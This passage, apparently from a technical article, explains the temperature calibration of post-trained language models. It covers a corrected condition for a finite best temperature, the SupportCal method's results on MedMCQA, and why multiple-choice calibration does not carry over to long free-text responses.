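The best temperature can be finite even when the base and trained models disagree. Luo, Wang and colleagues state that it is infinite whenever the base model gives the trained model's answer less than an equal share of the probability, but this is true for two options and not in general. Suppose the base model gives four options probabilities of 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.05, and the trained model gives them 0.46, 0.42, 0.06 and 0.06. The base model gives the trained model's answer 0.20, which is less than an equal share of 0.25, yet the best-fitting temperature is just under 1.

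*SupportCal* gives the correct condition for the best temperature to be finite. The trained model's average log-probability over the options must be higher when the options are weighted by the base model's probabilities than when they are weighted equally. The method built on this condition keeps the disagreements but gives less weight to the sharper ones. For 12 models on MedMCQA, it lowered the average calibration error from 6.7% with agreements only to 5.1%, without changing the trained models' answers.

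Post-training also changes more than the final probabilities. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training at each layer of the network. It argues that a temperature applied at the end can't correct the differences that arise in earlier layers.

### From one token to a long response

Multiple-choice tests avoid the two main difficulties of longer text. The answer is usually a single letter, so token-level and whole-response temperature are the same. The tests also compare only the probabilities of the listed options, so the probability that a higher temperature gives to other tokens doesn't matter. In the example with 50,000 nonsensical tokens, the temperature of 2.5 that repaired the RLHF model's confidence would make 87% of tokens in free text nonsense.

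Listing the options also removes differences in wording. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* notes that a model can express one answer as "Washington" or as "George Washington, the first US president", and says that good calibration should not be expected if the model can't see the choices. In an essay, there are an enormous number of ways to word the same idea, so a higher temperature can vary the wording while barely changing which idea the model chooses.

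In the earlier case of two equally likely ideas and an 80/20 preference, training at $\beta=0.1$ raises the odds of the preferred idea to about a million to one. If the model commits to an idea with a single token, a token-level temperature of 1.4 lowers the odds only to about 20,000 to one. Lowering them to the raters' four to one requires a temperature of 10, which would make the rest of the response unreadable. Mixing the trained model with its reference at $\lambda=0.1$ also gives four to one, but keeps nonsense as rare as it was before training.
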